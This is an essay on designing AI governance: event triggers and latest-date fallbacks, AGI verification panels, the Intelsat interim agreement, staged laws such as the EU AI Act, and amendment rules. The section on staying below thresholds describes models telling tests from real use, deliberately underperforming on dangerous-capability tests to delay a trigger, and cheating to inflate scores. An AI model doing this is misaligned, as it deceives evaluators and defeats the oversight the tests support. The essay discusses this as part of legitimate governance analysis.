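A precise threshold also needs a rule for doubtful cases. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as a roughly twofold acceleration, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. If the threshold were a twofold acceleration, no panel could say with confidence whether it had been crossed. The law could require proof that a developer had crossed the threshold, or require the developer to show that it had not. Aviation regulators take the second approach with some of the software tools used in certification. When a tool's operating environment changes, the company using it must show that the new environment is equivalent or qualify the tool again (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). A similar rule for AI would catch more real cases but cause more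 false alarms.

Anthropic's finding had limited automatic consequences. Zinner reports that the company plans to keep fuller records of its critical development work, do more security research and test its models' behaviour more systematically. Its policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Immediately after the finding, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

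Anthropic took further steps on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presents these steps as voluntary and as a start towards the legislation he wants. They may be worthwhile, but a company that decides how to respond only after a warning can also choose a weaker response.

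The finding also did not require any legislature to meet. Anthropic published it in an amended prospectus for its share sale, and Zinner could find no separate announcement. A public trigger should require whoever certifies that the threshold has been reached to notify the body that has to decide, and give that body a deadline to respond.

### The panel for verifying AGI

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave OpenAI a reason to declare early that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of Microsoft's rights were due to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI's board had the authority to decide when that was. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI.

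Having a panel certify OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI was a clear improvement. OpenAI knows most about its own systems but stood to gain from a positive finding, so it made sense to let it start the process but not decide the result. The public announcement left out who would sit on the panel and what test they would use. The missing test is important because experts disagree about what counts as AGI, so two equally honest panels could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

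This arrangement would not work unchanged for a public decision. Only OpenAI could start the process, so the panel had no role if the company built AGI and said nothing. That was reasonable in a commercial contract, because the main danger to Microsoft was an early declaration. But a law that restricted developers once they reached AGI would give them a reason to stay silent, so regulators and outside evaluators would need the right to call in the panel themselves.

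### False alarms and missed alarms

An example shows what a panel adds to a benchmark. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that an intelligence explosion has just begun. The benchmark detects it 90% of the time and gives a false alarm in 5% of the months when nothing has happened. Then only about 27% of its alarms are real, and there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no explosion.

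Suppose a panel confirms 90% of the real alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 77% of the confirmed alarms are real, and the chance of a false alarm in a quiet year falls to 6%. But the chance of missing a real event in its first month rises from 10% to 19%. The panel would be less useful if it relied on the same flawed tests as the benchmark, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes.

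A false alarm under MacAskill's plan would delay AI development by a month, and governments might ignore the next alarm. If the alarm failed to go off when it should, the convention might never meet, or might meet only after one country no longer needed anyone else's agreement. It makes sense to set a low threshold for a response that causes little disruption, such as calling the panel together, and a higher one for a pause.

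Errors in a benchmark can make a trigger go off at the wrong time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, finds that the doubling time is quite reliable, but that a systematic error in the human task times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With time horizons doubling every 131 days, a trigger set at a fixed time horizon could go off about five months too early or too late.

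An accurate benchmark can also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those on real work inside AI companies, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. On METR's trend, a 33-fold gap equals about 22 months of progress, so a trigger based on the benchmark could fire almost two years before AI could do work of that length in practice.

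The opposite mistake becomes more likely as models become too capable for the tests to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also lacks the capacity to test every important model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) confirm in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Longer tests are expensive because people have to attempt the tasks too. Having experts attempt 50 tasks twice, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours. A law with an event trigger should therefore fund the measurements, or the indicator may stop working before AI reaches the threshold.

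### Staying just below the threshold

People who would be worse off if a threshold were crossed have a reason to stay just below it. In France, where many labour regulations have applied to companies with 50 or more employees, economists found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. An AI developer could plan a training run slightly below 10²⁵ operations and make up the difference with better data or algorithms. If the threshold measured capability instead, the developer could test a weaker version of the model or delay testing until after an important launch. Regulators can make this harder by choosing when to test and by giving the panel discretion over borderline cases, though discretion also makes the rule less predictable for honest companies.

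Models may affect their own test results. The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly and delay the trigger. It could also inflate its score by cheating, which is why METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its answers, but the score alone often doesn't show whether it did.

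There is a strong case against relying on a single benchmark, because a model can distort its score on one test more easily than it can change a company's records of how much research its AI systems do, or national figures for investment and output. The economic figures would probably arrive too late to be the only warning, and companies control their own records. But if the indicators disagreed, the panel would at least know to investigate.

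### Why a trigger needs a latest date

An event trigger can fail without anyone noticing. AI might never reach the threshold, or might cause serious problems without reaching it. The panel might lose its funding, or its members might be unable to agree. In each case the existing rule continues by default, and no missed deadline draws attention to it.

Setting a latest possible date prevents an arrangement from continuing indefinitely if its trigger never occurs. The 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had such a date for some of its terms. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft was to last until the panel verified AGI, with no latest date, so it could continue indefinitely if that never happened.

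Zietsman recommends a similar combination for the documents that tell AI systems what they may do, such as an AI agent's instructions. Each document would list the events that require a new review, set a deadline for review even if none of those events occurs, and name the person responsible for starting the review. The recommendation suits a statute equally well. Naming an official helps because otherwise an expert panel and a ministry could each assume that the other was watching for the events.

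Reaching the latest date should not always have the same consequence as the event. Suppose MacAskill's convention had to meet when the panel found that an intelligence explosion had begun, or by the start of 2029 at the latest. If no explosion had begun by then, a month's pause in AI development would be hard to justify, but the delegates could still discuss the harm from gradual progress and decide whether the threshold was right. Governments that never expected an intelligence explosion would also have to be more careful about what they promised, since they would have to attend either way.

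## Interim agreements and staged commitments

An interim agreement is useful when parties cannot wait for a trigger or a review date before acting. It lets them begin on temporary terms but commits them to negotiate permanent ones later. Governments that want a joint AGI project, for example, need someone to run it before they know who should control it in the long run. The temporary terms usually favour whoever is strongest at the start, so the agreement's value depends mostly on whether the later negotiation takes place and changes them.

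### Intelsat's temporary terms

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in 1964 that founded Intelsat, which would own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how quickly this happened. In August 1962 Congress created a company, Comsat, to build such a system with other countries, although nobody had yet discussed the plan with them. The interim agreement followed two years later, and Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965.

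Comsat managed the system under a committee of members, whose votes depended on how much each was expected to use it. The US began with 60.1%. New members could take no more than 17% of the votes in total, which guaranteed the US at least 50.5%. (These figures do not quite fit, since a 17% cut would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%. The quotas annexed to the agreement put the American share at 61%, which does fit.)

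The US needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

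The agreement also set out a process for replacing it. Article IX required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, after which the US had to convene a conference. An American paper of October 1967 in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* discusses this article. Any arrangements the delegates agreed on had to follow the founding principles, stay open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give every party a say in policy.

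The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened the following February. Delegates needed three conferences to reach an agreement. A preparatory committee reduced the number of rival proposals, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and a working group spent most of 1970 turning it into a draft. Delegates agreed on the text in May 1971, and it came into force in February 1973, after two-thirds of the members had signed.

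| | Interim agreement (1964) | Permanent agreement (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, at least 50.5% later | At most 40%, regardless of use |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

These were real losses for the US. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a US briefing paper written before the talks, shows that the US had wanted Comsat to remain the manager, at least for the time being.

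### Why the talks took place

The wording of Article IX helped because it set a deadline and named the body that would write the report and the government that would call the conference. The UN Charter's review clause, by contrast, let the General Assembly put off its conference indefinitely.

But Article IX could not force the US to accept less power. The interim agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, so the US would remain in control for as long as the parties failed to agree. American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The agreement aimed for permanent terms by January 1970, but they came three years late, and until then the US retained its majority and Comsat its role.

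The US had political reasons to compromise. It had founded Intelsat largely to win goodwill during the Cold War, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. By 1969 Intelsat had about 69 members. Abbott Washburn, who helped lead the American delegation, recalled in an interview for COMSAT's history project that they wanted an international organisation that the US did not dominate.

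The United States also had less to lose by then. In the early 1960s the telephone company AT&T was planning a network of medium-altitude satellites that would mostly have served rich countries. The US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and work with simpler ground stations. Its early control of Intelsat let it choose them, and by 1969 the system covered every continent. Forethought describes this as trading long-term influence for speed and short-term control. The Europeans could accept weak terms in 1964 because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position later.

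The drafters could have reduced the incentive to stall by putting an end date on the extra American votes. If the US share had been set to fall to 40% in January 1970 with or without a new agreement, the US would have gained nothing by delaying. Other members might then have stalled, hoping to get even more, so this kind of fallback works best when it lies between what the two sides want.

### Where the comparison with AGI weakens

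Forethought considers Intelsat a promising model for an international AGI project. A few allies could sign an interim agreement quickly and admit other countries later, perhaps with less access to the technology. Because AGI could be so valuable, even a small share might persuade a country to join.

The biggest difference is that the leader's advantage may grow. If AI speeds up AI research, a country that is slightly ahead when it signs could be far ahead when the talks begin. It would then have little reason to give up votes, and the other members would have little to bargain with. Forethought accepts that the US might be less willing to promise later talks if it expected its dominance to increase. The US might also promise them and then lose interest.

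Early control also matters more with AGI than it did with Intelsat. Intelsat kept using geostationary satellites after the United States lost its majority, but that early choice did not prevent the other members from taking over management. Whoever ran an AGI project in its first years could decide whose instructions the AI follows, which might settle most of what the later conference was supposed to negotiate.

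Governments were also more involved in satellite technology than they are in AI. The US government developed much of the technology and controlled all the launchers, while private companies lead AI development and own nearly all the specialised chips. A government could therefore sign an AGI treaty before it had much control over the project it was promising to share. The military uses of AGI would make sharing even harder.

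American allies have more leverage than they had in 1964. The US depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. But this leverage could disappear once the US has its own chipmaking industry or enough chips to build AGI. Allies would be wise to use it to secure lasting terms at the start, instead of counting on being just as important in a few years.

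### Bootstrapping and lock-in escape velocity

Intelsat's interim period lasted eight and a half years, which could be far too long for AGI. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggests much shorter steps. "Viatopia" is his word for a society that is on track for a near-best outcome, whatever that outcome turns out to be.

In MacAskill's main example of what he calls bootstrapping, the country that leads in AI pauses frontier development for a month as an intelligence explosion begins. If its leaders find they need longer, they add another month, and perhaps several more. Similarly, a global convention with a month to settle questions such as AI rights could adopt a constitution that lasts only a year, and use the year to negotiate the next one.

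A month is much easier to agree on than the decades some people want. Leaders would decide on each extension with more information and better AI advisers than anyone has today. MacAskill also hopes a little reflection would convince them that they need more. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and it may lengthen that wait.

Power can grow in the same way, as in lock-in escape velocity, where rulers use each period in office to secure a longer one. MacAskill adds that control can also deepen. A group might at first only ensure it stays in office, and later fix particular laws or values. A society could therefore pass the point of no return before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

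Jacob Watts commented on the post that MacAskill's successive constitutions, lasting first a month and then a year, looked like a gradual slide into lock-in. He noted that rulers have an obvious motive to extend their power, but that it is less clear why a month of reflection would lead to more. *Why viatopia is important* suggests one possible reason. If people had already worked out several good plans for the future, they would want time to compare them before carrying one out.

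An interim arrangement is probably more likely to be renewed until it becomes permanent if it strengthens the people who decide on renewal. A pause tends to weaken the country that extends it, because its rivals can catch up. A one-year constitution is more dangerous, because whoever governs under it may control the police, the budget and the most capable AI systems when the year ends. Its drafters could at least bar the interim government from choosing the delegates who write the next constitution.

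Another commenter, OscarD, worried that people who favour fast AI progress would see a short pause as a slippery slope to an endless one, and so refuse to support it. Their fear would be reasonable. If a pause started at one month and each extension lasted twice as long as the period before it, five extensions would bring the total to 63 months. Reaching the same total with one-month extensions would take 62 separate decisions, any of which could end the pause.

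Requiring frequent renewals could end a pause too early. If each monthly extension had a 95% chance of approval, the pause would have only about a 57% chance of lasting a year. Governments could instead agree on a maximum length, such as six months, and require a new treaty for anything longer. That would probably reassure opponents more than a promise not to abuse the extensions.

### Deals that must come early or never

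Bootstrapping assumes that people will make better decisions if they wait. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse objects that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened.

One of Moorhouse's examples has two people, A and B, and two equally likely futures. In one, A gets 100 units of resources and B gets 25. In the other, the amounts are reversed. Both people are risk-averse, so each extra unit matters less to them the more they have. Moorhouse models this by treating how well off each person is as the square root of what they own.

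Without a deal, each has an expected utility of ½ × √100 + ½ × √25 = 7.5. If they agree to share equally, each gets 62.5 units in either future, and √62.5 is about 7.9. The deal makes both better off even though it creates no new resources. But once they know A has won, A would have to give up 37.5 units for nothing, so it would refuse.

Moorhouse applies the same reasoning to the US and China. He supposes that one of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1, and that each country values every tenfold increase equally. If a country's chance of winning is p, gambling on victory is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds that is only 100 units, so both countries would much prefer 5,000 each.

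The gain from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each country has received the least it would accept:

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | about 3,980 | about 2.5 | about 6,000 |
| 95% | about 6,310 | about 1.6 | about 3,700 |
| 99% | about 9,120 | about 1.1 | about 880 |

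Waiting therefore reduces the expected gain from a deal, even if nobody knows which country will pull ahead. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year one country or the other will have a 90% chance of winning. A deal next year would produce a gain of about 6,000 whichever country was ahead, compared with 9,800 for a deal now. Moorhouse shows that in his model the expected gain never rises with time, whatever the starting odds.

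People could also make deals that depend on which moral view is correct. Suppose a moral view has a 10% chance of being correct, and resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ava wants to do as much good as possible, Ben only wants to own more, and each will have 50 units of resources. Ben promises Ava all his units if the view proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good Ava expects to do almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040. A similar deal could depend on which theory of consciousness turns out to be right, as judged by an AI system that both sides trust.

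These examples show that deferral can destroy something valuable, but how valuable depends heavily on the assumptions. If the US and China only wanted resources, and valued the last unit as much as the first, they would gain nothing by sharing. To benefit from a deal, they also have to roughly agree on each side's odds of winning, and each government may think its own country will win.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. Powerful countries have often broken deals with weaker ones, as noted by a reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's short version of the argument. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the deal once, or build AI systems that enforce the deal even against their own makers. He is unsure whether either idea would work, but is more hopeful than not.

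People may also make early deals they later regret. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation, quickly sold them for very little. Moorhouse would consider limiting the share of future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when they were made.

### What to fix early and what to leave open

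Moorhouse also considers an interim version, in which two powers divide only the resources they are likely to use within 20 years and promise to negotiate the rest later. He compares this with the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But if one power is much stronger when the 20 years end, it can demand better terms. Both might therefore race to gain strength as the date approached, and the original deal could collapse.

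The parties could avoid much of this loss by guaranteeing each other a minimum share early and leaving the rest open. Suppose the winner in Moorhouse's model, with even odds, must leave the loser 10% of the resources. Each country then faces an equal chance of 9,000 or 1,000 units, which it values the same as a guaranteed 3,000. This is less than the 5,000 from an equal split, but 30 times the value of having no deal. Even a 1% guarantee would be worth about 1,000. The winner would also be less tempted to break a promise to give up 10% than one to give up half.

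Such terms should be settled early because agreement on them depends on no party knowing whether it will later be strong or weak. The same is true of the rules for the later talks, such as who convenes them and how many votes each member has. In 1964 Intelsat's founders named the US as convener and required the permanent terms to protect existing investments, but they let the later conference set its own decision-making procedure.

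Questions about how to use resources, or which AI systems can suffer, are better left until people know more. Moorhouse suggests that early deals could cover who owns resources but not what the owners do with them. However, deciding ownership early could still limit later decisions. If two governments divided all the resources of space between their own citizens, there might be none left for AI systems that later gained the right to own property. An early deal could therefore keep some resources in reserve.

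The parties can also rule out a few outcomes without choosing among the rest. *Carving up the future* gives examples that almost everyone might already reject, including immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. A ban on training AI systems to lie about suffering would be especially useful, because such training would corrupt the evidence that later legislators need.

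### Laws that start in stages

Legislators can also pass a law now but apply it in stages. This gives companies time to prepare and lets legislators correct the later stages using experience from the earlier ones. It also gives opponents time to attack rules that have not yet taken effect.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products like medical devices.

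In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a delay of 12 months. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explained that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervision.

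The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes a more flexible timetable that the European Commission had proposed. The rules would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable guidance were available, and to AI in products twelve months after, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The final law dropped this event trigger and kept only the dates. Companies can plan for fixed dates more easily, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

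According to the law firm Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the official text appeared on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The deadline had forced legislators to act, and they chose to postpone the rules, arguing that companies would have struggled to follow them without standards. Still, companies that had prepared on time got little reward and may take the next deadline less seriously.

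The same amendment makes the Act stricter by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect in its original form. Legislators passed it in May 2024 to regulate AI in important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, and companies had until February 2026 to prepare. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) describes strong opposition from industry and reservations from the governor, Jared Polis. Legislators could not agree on a revision, so they moved the start to 30 June 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened. On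 14 May Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a law due to start on 1 January 2027.

During the two-year wait, opponents had time to organise, but legislators gained no experience of the law because no company had to follow it. Nobody had benefited from it yet, so few people had anything to lose when it disappeared. The EU at least had some rules in operation when it considered changing the others. A staged AI law should probably begin with something useful and cheap, such as accident reporting, so that legislators have evidence when companies ask them to postpone the rest.

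### A staged halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies staging to a much larger commitment. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the US and China would stop anyone from building AI smarter than people at every mental task, potentially for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that such AI could cause human extinction.

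The draft would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Governments would enforce these limits by registering and monitoring clusters of AI chips, beginning with the largest. The table gives cluster sizes in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of cluster | Deadline for registration | Time needed to reach the ban's threshold |
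|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 chips | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 chips | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 chips | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to train a banned model. It makes sense to base the stages on how quickly each cluster could become dangerous. The largest clusters are also the easiest to find, and they contain most of the chips.

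The political stages are much looser, and Scher and colleagues present their six as only one possible path. The US and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, then warn each other about large training runs, and then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full treaty would come into force in the fourth stage. The coalition would spend the fifth stage solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and the sixth building it safely.

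The plan has no dates or triggers for these six stages. Governments could stay at the second stage for years, exchanging information about training runs while companies moved closer to superintelligence. A deadline for each stage might slip, as the EU's did, but someone would at least have to ask for more time.

Once in force, the treaty imposing the halt would have no end date, whereas MacAskill's pause ends unless somebody extends it. An Executive Council, initially the US and China, would have to agree unanimously to amend the treaty. The conditions for lifting the halt might include strong controls on misuse and years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Members would hold a review conference every three years but would not have to decide whether these conditions had been met.

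The whaling moratorium has a similar design, and it has lasted for decades partly because a minority could block its removal. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, either the US or China could block removal of the restrictions alone. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would find this fallback much safer than a pause that could end after one failed vote. Scher and colleagues also try to prevent departures like those that weakened the moratorium. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and the others could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

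Opponents would have good reason to fear that this halt could become endless. The drafters could partly address this concern by writing the conditions for lifting the halt into the treaty and requiring an independent panel to report on each condition before every review conference. The US and China would then have to vote on whether to continue the halt, which would stay in force unless both chose to end it.

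## Amendment rules that keep a choice open

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let either the US or China block any change to the halt on superintelligence. This is a strict example of a reserved amendment procedure, a rule fixed in advance for changing an arrangement. Drafters use such procedures to give later decision-makers a practical way to change the arrangement and to stop anyone from settling the question too early. These aims conflict because most obstacles to a hasty change also hinder a well-considered one.

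### How many votes a change should need

The table shows what three common voting rules mean in a legislature of 100 members, all of whom vote.

| Rule | Votes needed for a change | Votes needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50 |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34 |
| Three-quarters | 75 | 26 |

Suppose a 100-member legislature has postponed deciding whether AI systems may own property, and 48 members are in favour. A popular film about an AI companion then wins over another 20 for a few months. The resulting 68 votes would be enough under a simple majority or two-thirds rule, but not under a three-quarters rule. Ten years later, research on AI consciousness has persuaded 70 members, who are unlikely to change their minds. The three-quarters rule stops them too, much as the same threshold has kept the whaling moratorium in place.

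One day's vote count is a poor guide to whether opinion will last, and a second vote can provide better evidence. Nevada voters must approve citizen-initiated constitutional amendments at two consecutive elections, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. If the imaginary legislature required a simple majority twice, with an election in between, the 68 members would win the first vote and probably lose the second, while the 70 would win both. The disadvantage is the wait, which could be too long for a rule on dangerous AI systems but seems reasonable for one on property.

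A three-quarters rule would also let 26 members keep AI systems as company property without winning a vote to do so. Drafters could avoid this by requiring a large majority for any permanent answer, including confirming the present rule. A simple majority could still change the interim rule for a few years at a time.

### The slave trade before 1808

The drafters of the US Constitution used an amendment rule to prevent a decision for twenty years. Article I barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that clause until the same year.

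An ordinary amendment needed the approval of three-quarters of the states, or ten of the original thirteen. John Rutledge of South Carolina had warned the other delegates that his state, North Carolina and Georgia would not accept the Constitution unless it protected the slave trade. Without the ban on amendments, the other ten states could have ratified an amendment against the trade over the objections of these three.

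In December 1806, President Jefferson asked for a ban on importing enslaved people. Congress passed one in March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. By then every state except South Carolina had banned the trade, so there was already a majority for ending it. Some slaveholders also stood to gain, because a ban on imports would raise the price of the people they held. The constitutional date gave legislators a target for having a law ready, but it did not create this majority.

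The delay let traders bring tens of thousands more kidnapped Africans into the country. After South Carolina reopened its ports at the end of 1803, ships landed roughly 40,000 people there in four years, and others died on the way. The survivors and their children were enslaved for life. They had no say in the compromise, and although Congress acted promptly in 1807, that did not help them. Even after the ban, slavery remained legal in parts of the US until 1865.

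The delegates who drafted the U.S. Constitution put off any federal ban on the slave trade until 1808 to get the southern states to join, not because they needed to learn more about it. Several of them already condemned the trade, and Madison objected that twenty years was long enough for it to do all the harm people feared. Someone proposing to bar all legal protection for AI systems until 2046 should have to show that we would learn something by waiting, because if some of those systems can suffer, they would be harmed by a bargain they took no part in. A safer rule would postpone only permanent decisions and allow temporary protections in the meantime.

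Until 1808, Article V also protected from amendment a rule that certain direct taxes must be proportional to each state's population. Suber points out in *Amendment by Sunset Clause* that when this kind of protection ends, the rule stays in force but can be amended. The tax rule remained in force after 1808, and the country did not exempt income taxes from it until 1913. Drafters who want a rule reconsidered when its protection ends therefore need to add a duty to review it.

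Suber notes that a clause could also switch a rule repeatedly between protected and unprotected. An AGI project's charter could use such a clause to forbid amendments for three years, allow them for six months, and then forbid them again. Members would know when to prepare proposals, and the managers could not rewrite the charter whenever they had a temporary majority. The charter would still need an emergency procedure, since three years could be a very long time during an intelligence explosion.

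### Asking voters whether to start again

American states held 250 constitutional conventions between 1776 and 1986, and fourteen states still have to ask voters periodically whether to call another. Ballotpedia's *Fourteen states require periodic votes on a constitutional convention question* lists five that ask every 10 years, Michigan, which asks every 16, and eight that are supposed to ask every 20. The requirement is meant to put the question to voters even when legislators oppose a convention, since legislators may not want anyone to reconsider their powers. If voters say yes, delegates meet to draft changes, which normally go back to the voters for approval.

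concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 19 votes from 1965 to 1984, of which eight led to conventions. (The table shows Montana rejecting a convention in 1970, but Montana in fact approved one, and it produced the state's present constitution.) The last approval was in Rhode Island in 1984. The convention there sent 14 amendments to voters in 1986, according to Ballotpedia's *Convention-referred constitutional amendment*.

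Since then, states have asked the question 38 times, counting Rhode Island in 2024 and Michigan in 2026, and no convention has followed. Some earlier votes were close. New Hampshire came within one percentage point of approving a convention in both 1992 and 2002. But no state has reached 45% support since 2010.

More people voted for a constitutional convention than against it in Hawaii in 1996 (163,869 to 160,153) and in Maryland in 2010 (897,239 to 751,228). Neither state held one, because their legislatures argued that the proposal needed a majority of everyone who had voted in the election, including people who left this question blank. J.H. Snider, the organiser of concon.info and a supporter of conventions, accuses the legislatures of exploiting vague wording. An amendment rule needs to specify whether the required majority is of everyone who votes in the election or only of those who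 answer the question.

Michigan's voters again rejected a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. Dailey (2026), in *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*, reports that 75.5% of votes were against it when the Associated Press called the result, with 15% of the vote counted. Support had risen slowly, from 23% in 1978 to 28% in 1994 and 33% in 2010. The state last approved a convention in 1961.

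### Whether repeated refusals are a failure

Michigan's voters made a decision when they had a clear opportunity to reopen their constitution and chose to keep it. They also had other ways to change it. There have been 98 proposals to amend the 1963 constitution, including 31 on taxation, according to an analysis carried by Michigan Business Network. People who can vote on a particular tax rule have less need for a convention that could change any part of the constitution.

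Oklahoma voters seem to value being asked whether to hold a constitutional convention, even when they intend to say no. In 1970, 76% voted against a convention. In 1994, the legislature proposed abolishing the requirement to ask, and 52% voted to keep it.

A less reassuring explanation for the refusals is that a convention can propose almost anything, so voters have to compare a constitution they know with one that nobody has written. Groups with opposite aims may all prefer the present text to that risk. In Michigan, opponents of the convention included both Planned Parenthood and Right to Life, which are on opposite sides of the abortion debate. House (2026), in *Michigan elections*, reports that the coalition against the convention spent nearly $3 million. The coalition warned about the cost of a convention and argued that special interests could use it to overturn provisions such as the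 2022 abortion rights amendment.

On the same day, Michigan's voters approved a ban on campaign spending by regulated utilities and large government contractors. They were evidently willing to change how politics works when they could read the proposal first. This is only one election, and the spending ban was an ordinary law, but the result fits the idea that people reject constitutional conventions partly because the question is so broad.

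A periodic vote on whether to reopen all the rules on AI would probably have the same problem. AI companies and campaigners for AI rights could both oppose reopening them, each fearing that the other would do better in the negotiations. If each vote instead covered one subject, and at least two draft alternatives were published beforehand, a majority for keeping the existing rule would be much better evidence that people wanted it.

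Oklahoma is a clearer case of failure. Its constitution requires the question to be put to voters at least every 20 years, but they have not voted on it since 1970. The other 13 states assign responsibility for arranging the vote in their constitutions or other laws, while Oklahoma's constitution names no one. In August 2026 Governor Kevin Stitt ordered a vote for April 2027. The attorney general replied that only the legislature could start the process, by passing a measure for the governor to sign. News From The States reports that a former legislator, Mark McBride, then asked the state's Supreme Court to rule against the governor.

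In *Lawmakers have ignored an Oklahoma constitutional edict for years*, Snider (2026) blames the legislature. That seems fair, but the drafters made the edict easy to ignore by relying on the legislature to call a vote that was supposed to bypass it. They could have told the secretary of state to put the question on the ballot, as Illinois and Missouri do.

### Changing the EU's AI Act without a new law

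Many of the changes that AI rules need do not warrant a new law, let alone an entire convention. Kolt and colleagues expect the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, but note that it contains quicker ways to change some key provisions. The most important is the delegated act, a rule that the European Commission adopts under a power granted by the EU's legislators.

The Commission can use delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses, which carry extra duties for the companies involved. It can add a use only if that use falls within one of eight areas already in the Act, such as education, employment or law enforcement, and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection.

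The Commission can also change the Act's computation threshold for systemic risk, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It could raise the threshold to avoid covering routine models, or lower it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

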